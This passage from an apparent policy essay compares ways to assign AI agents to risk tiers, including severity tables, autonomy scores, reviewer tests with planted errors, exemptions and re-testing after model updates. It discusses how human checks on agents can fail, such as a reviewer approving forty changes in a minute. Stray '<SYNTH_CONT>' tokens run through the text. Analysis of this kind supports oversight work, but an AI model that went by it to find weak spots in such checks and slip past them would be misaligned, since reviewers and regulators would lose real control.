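| Moderate: $10,000 to $100,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious: $100,000 to $1 million | 2 | 3 |
| Extreme: over $1 million, or a death | 3 | 4 |

Tier 4 would carry the strictest duties. Each of the middle rows covers a tenfold range of losses, so a check that catches at least 90% of harmful errors could reasonably lower the tier by one. If a reviewer caught all 29 planted errors in a test, that would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the reviewer meets the 90% threshold.

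The table would sort some of the agents discussed so far as follows:

| Agent | Worst plausible loss | Tested check? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended agent with only a calculator | Minor | No | 1 |
| Reminder agent, if only staff can add meetings | Minor | No | 1 |
| Reminder agent that reads outsiders' invitations and could leak confidential meetings | Moderate or serious | No | 2 or 3 |
| Database agent whose engineer passes the test | Serious | Yes | 2 |
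| Database agent whose engineer approves forty changes in a minute | Serious | No | 3 |
| Unattended agent that sends commands to a chemical plant | Extreme | No | 4 |

Two agents with the same autonomy can now be three tiers apart, and removing a working check still raises the tier of any agent that could do more than minor damage. Reducing the damage an agent could do, as Replit did when it separated its databases, can also lower the agent's tier.

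In the original 200-agent example, this approach would create three tiers: all low-stakes agents, supervised high-stakes agents and unsupervised high-stakes agents. Every agent in a higher tier would be more harmful than every agent in a lower one, and the tiers would explain about 96% of the variation in log harm, compared with 36% for autonomy alone.

These results depend on assessing severity correctly. If assessors misjudged the stakes of one agent in ten, the tiers would explain only about 60% of the variation. The errors would affect the top tier most. It would contain nine dangerous agents and nine harmless ones, because 90 low-stakes agents run at high autonomy and a tenth of them would be placed there by mistake. An agent drawn at random from the top tier would be more harmful than one from the middle tier only about half the time. A regulator would still find most of the harm in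 the upper two tiers, but shouldn't assume the top one is much worse than the one below.

### What the alternatives cost

No published study appears to have compared these options on deployed agents. Their designs suggest the following strengths and weaknesses:

| Option | Ordering test | Spread test | Repeatability test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score decides | Catches dangerous supervised agents, but leaves harmless unattended ones at the top | Weak, because the top tier is so mixed | One disputed score can change the tier | Strict duties for most agents |
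| Weighted or multiplied scores | Depends on the formula | Better if each step reflects a real ratio of harm | Disputes matter mainly near a cut-off | Choosing and defending the weights and cut-offs |
| Authority for each action | Doesn't rank agents | Good if actions of the same kind have similar consequences | Good for commands in a fixed format | Enforcement and logs |
| Hazard-first assessment | Good for the hazards it covers | Good for the hazards it covers | Good if inputs can be looked up, as on a population map | Slow preparation and review |
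| Severity adjusted for autonomy | Good if severity is right | Good if severity is right | Depends on agreement about severity | Estimating severity and testing reviewers |

More factors give assessors more to disagree about. Under ARC's rule, wrongly scoring a 3 on any one of twelve dimensions can put an agent in the top tier. If an assessor had a 3% chance of making that mistake on each dimension, an agent that deserved no 3s would end up in the top tier 31% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and hope that detailed guidance will help, but the car-safety practitioners who received written rules still disagreed. The severity table needs only two judgements, whether a check has passed a test and how severe the harm could be. The first should be easy to verify, and the machinery assessors disagreed less about severity than about exposure and avoidability.

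Putting too many agents in the top tier also wastes reviewers' attention. ARC's high-risk agents may need outside validation, continuous monitoring and approval from the company's board. If the board had to review the reminder agent and dozens like it, its members would probably start approving them without much thought, just as people do with an agent's permission prompts. Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive, and reply that flagging dangerous features early lets developers build in protection while it is still easy. That argument is convincing for an agent that handles medical records, but much less so for one that qualifies only because it sends reminders without supervision.

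Detailed hazard assessments take the most time. If each took 40 hours to write and review, a company with 200 agents would need 8,000 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work. SORA reduces this burden. EASA publishes standard scenarios and ready-made risk assessments for common types of flight, so many operators never need to do their own. Operators who do need one can ask the regulator to check their risk level before they gather all the evidence, and when the required robustness is low, they can mostly declare that they comply.

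Regulators could publish similar ready-made assessments for common agents, such as ones that reset passwords or schedule meetings. A quick severity check could then show which of the remaining agents need a full assessment. In the 200-agent example, exempting the low-stakes half would save 4,000 hours. Companies would have a reason to describe their agents in ways that fit an exemption, so a regulator would need to check some descriptions against the agents' actual permissions.

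Assessments also go out of date. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's rules, when a provider releases a new version of an agent's underlying model, the company using the agent suspends it until it passes its tests again. The rules allow no exceptions in the upper two tiers. If a bank ran 50 such agents on the same model, one update would stop all of them. Reviewing the agents while they kept working would avoid the interruption, but until the review was finished, the bank would be relying on test results from a model it no longer used.
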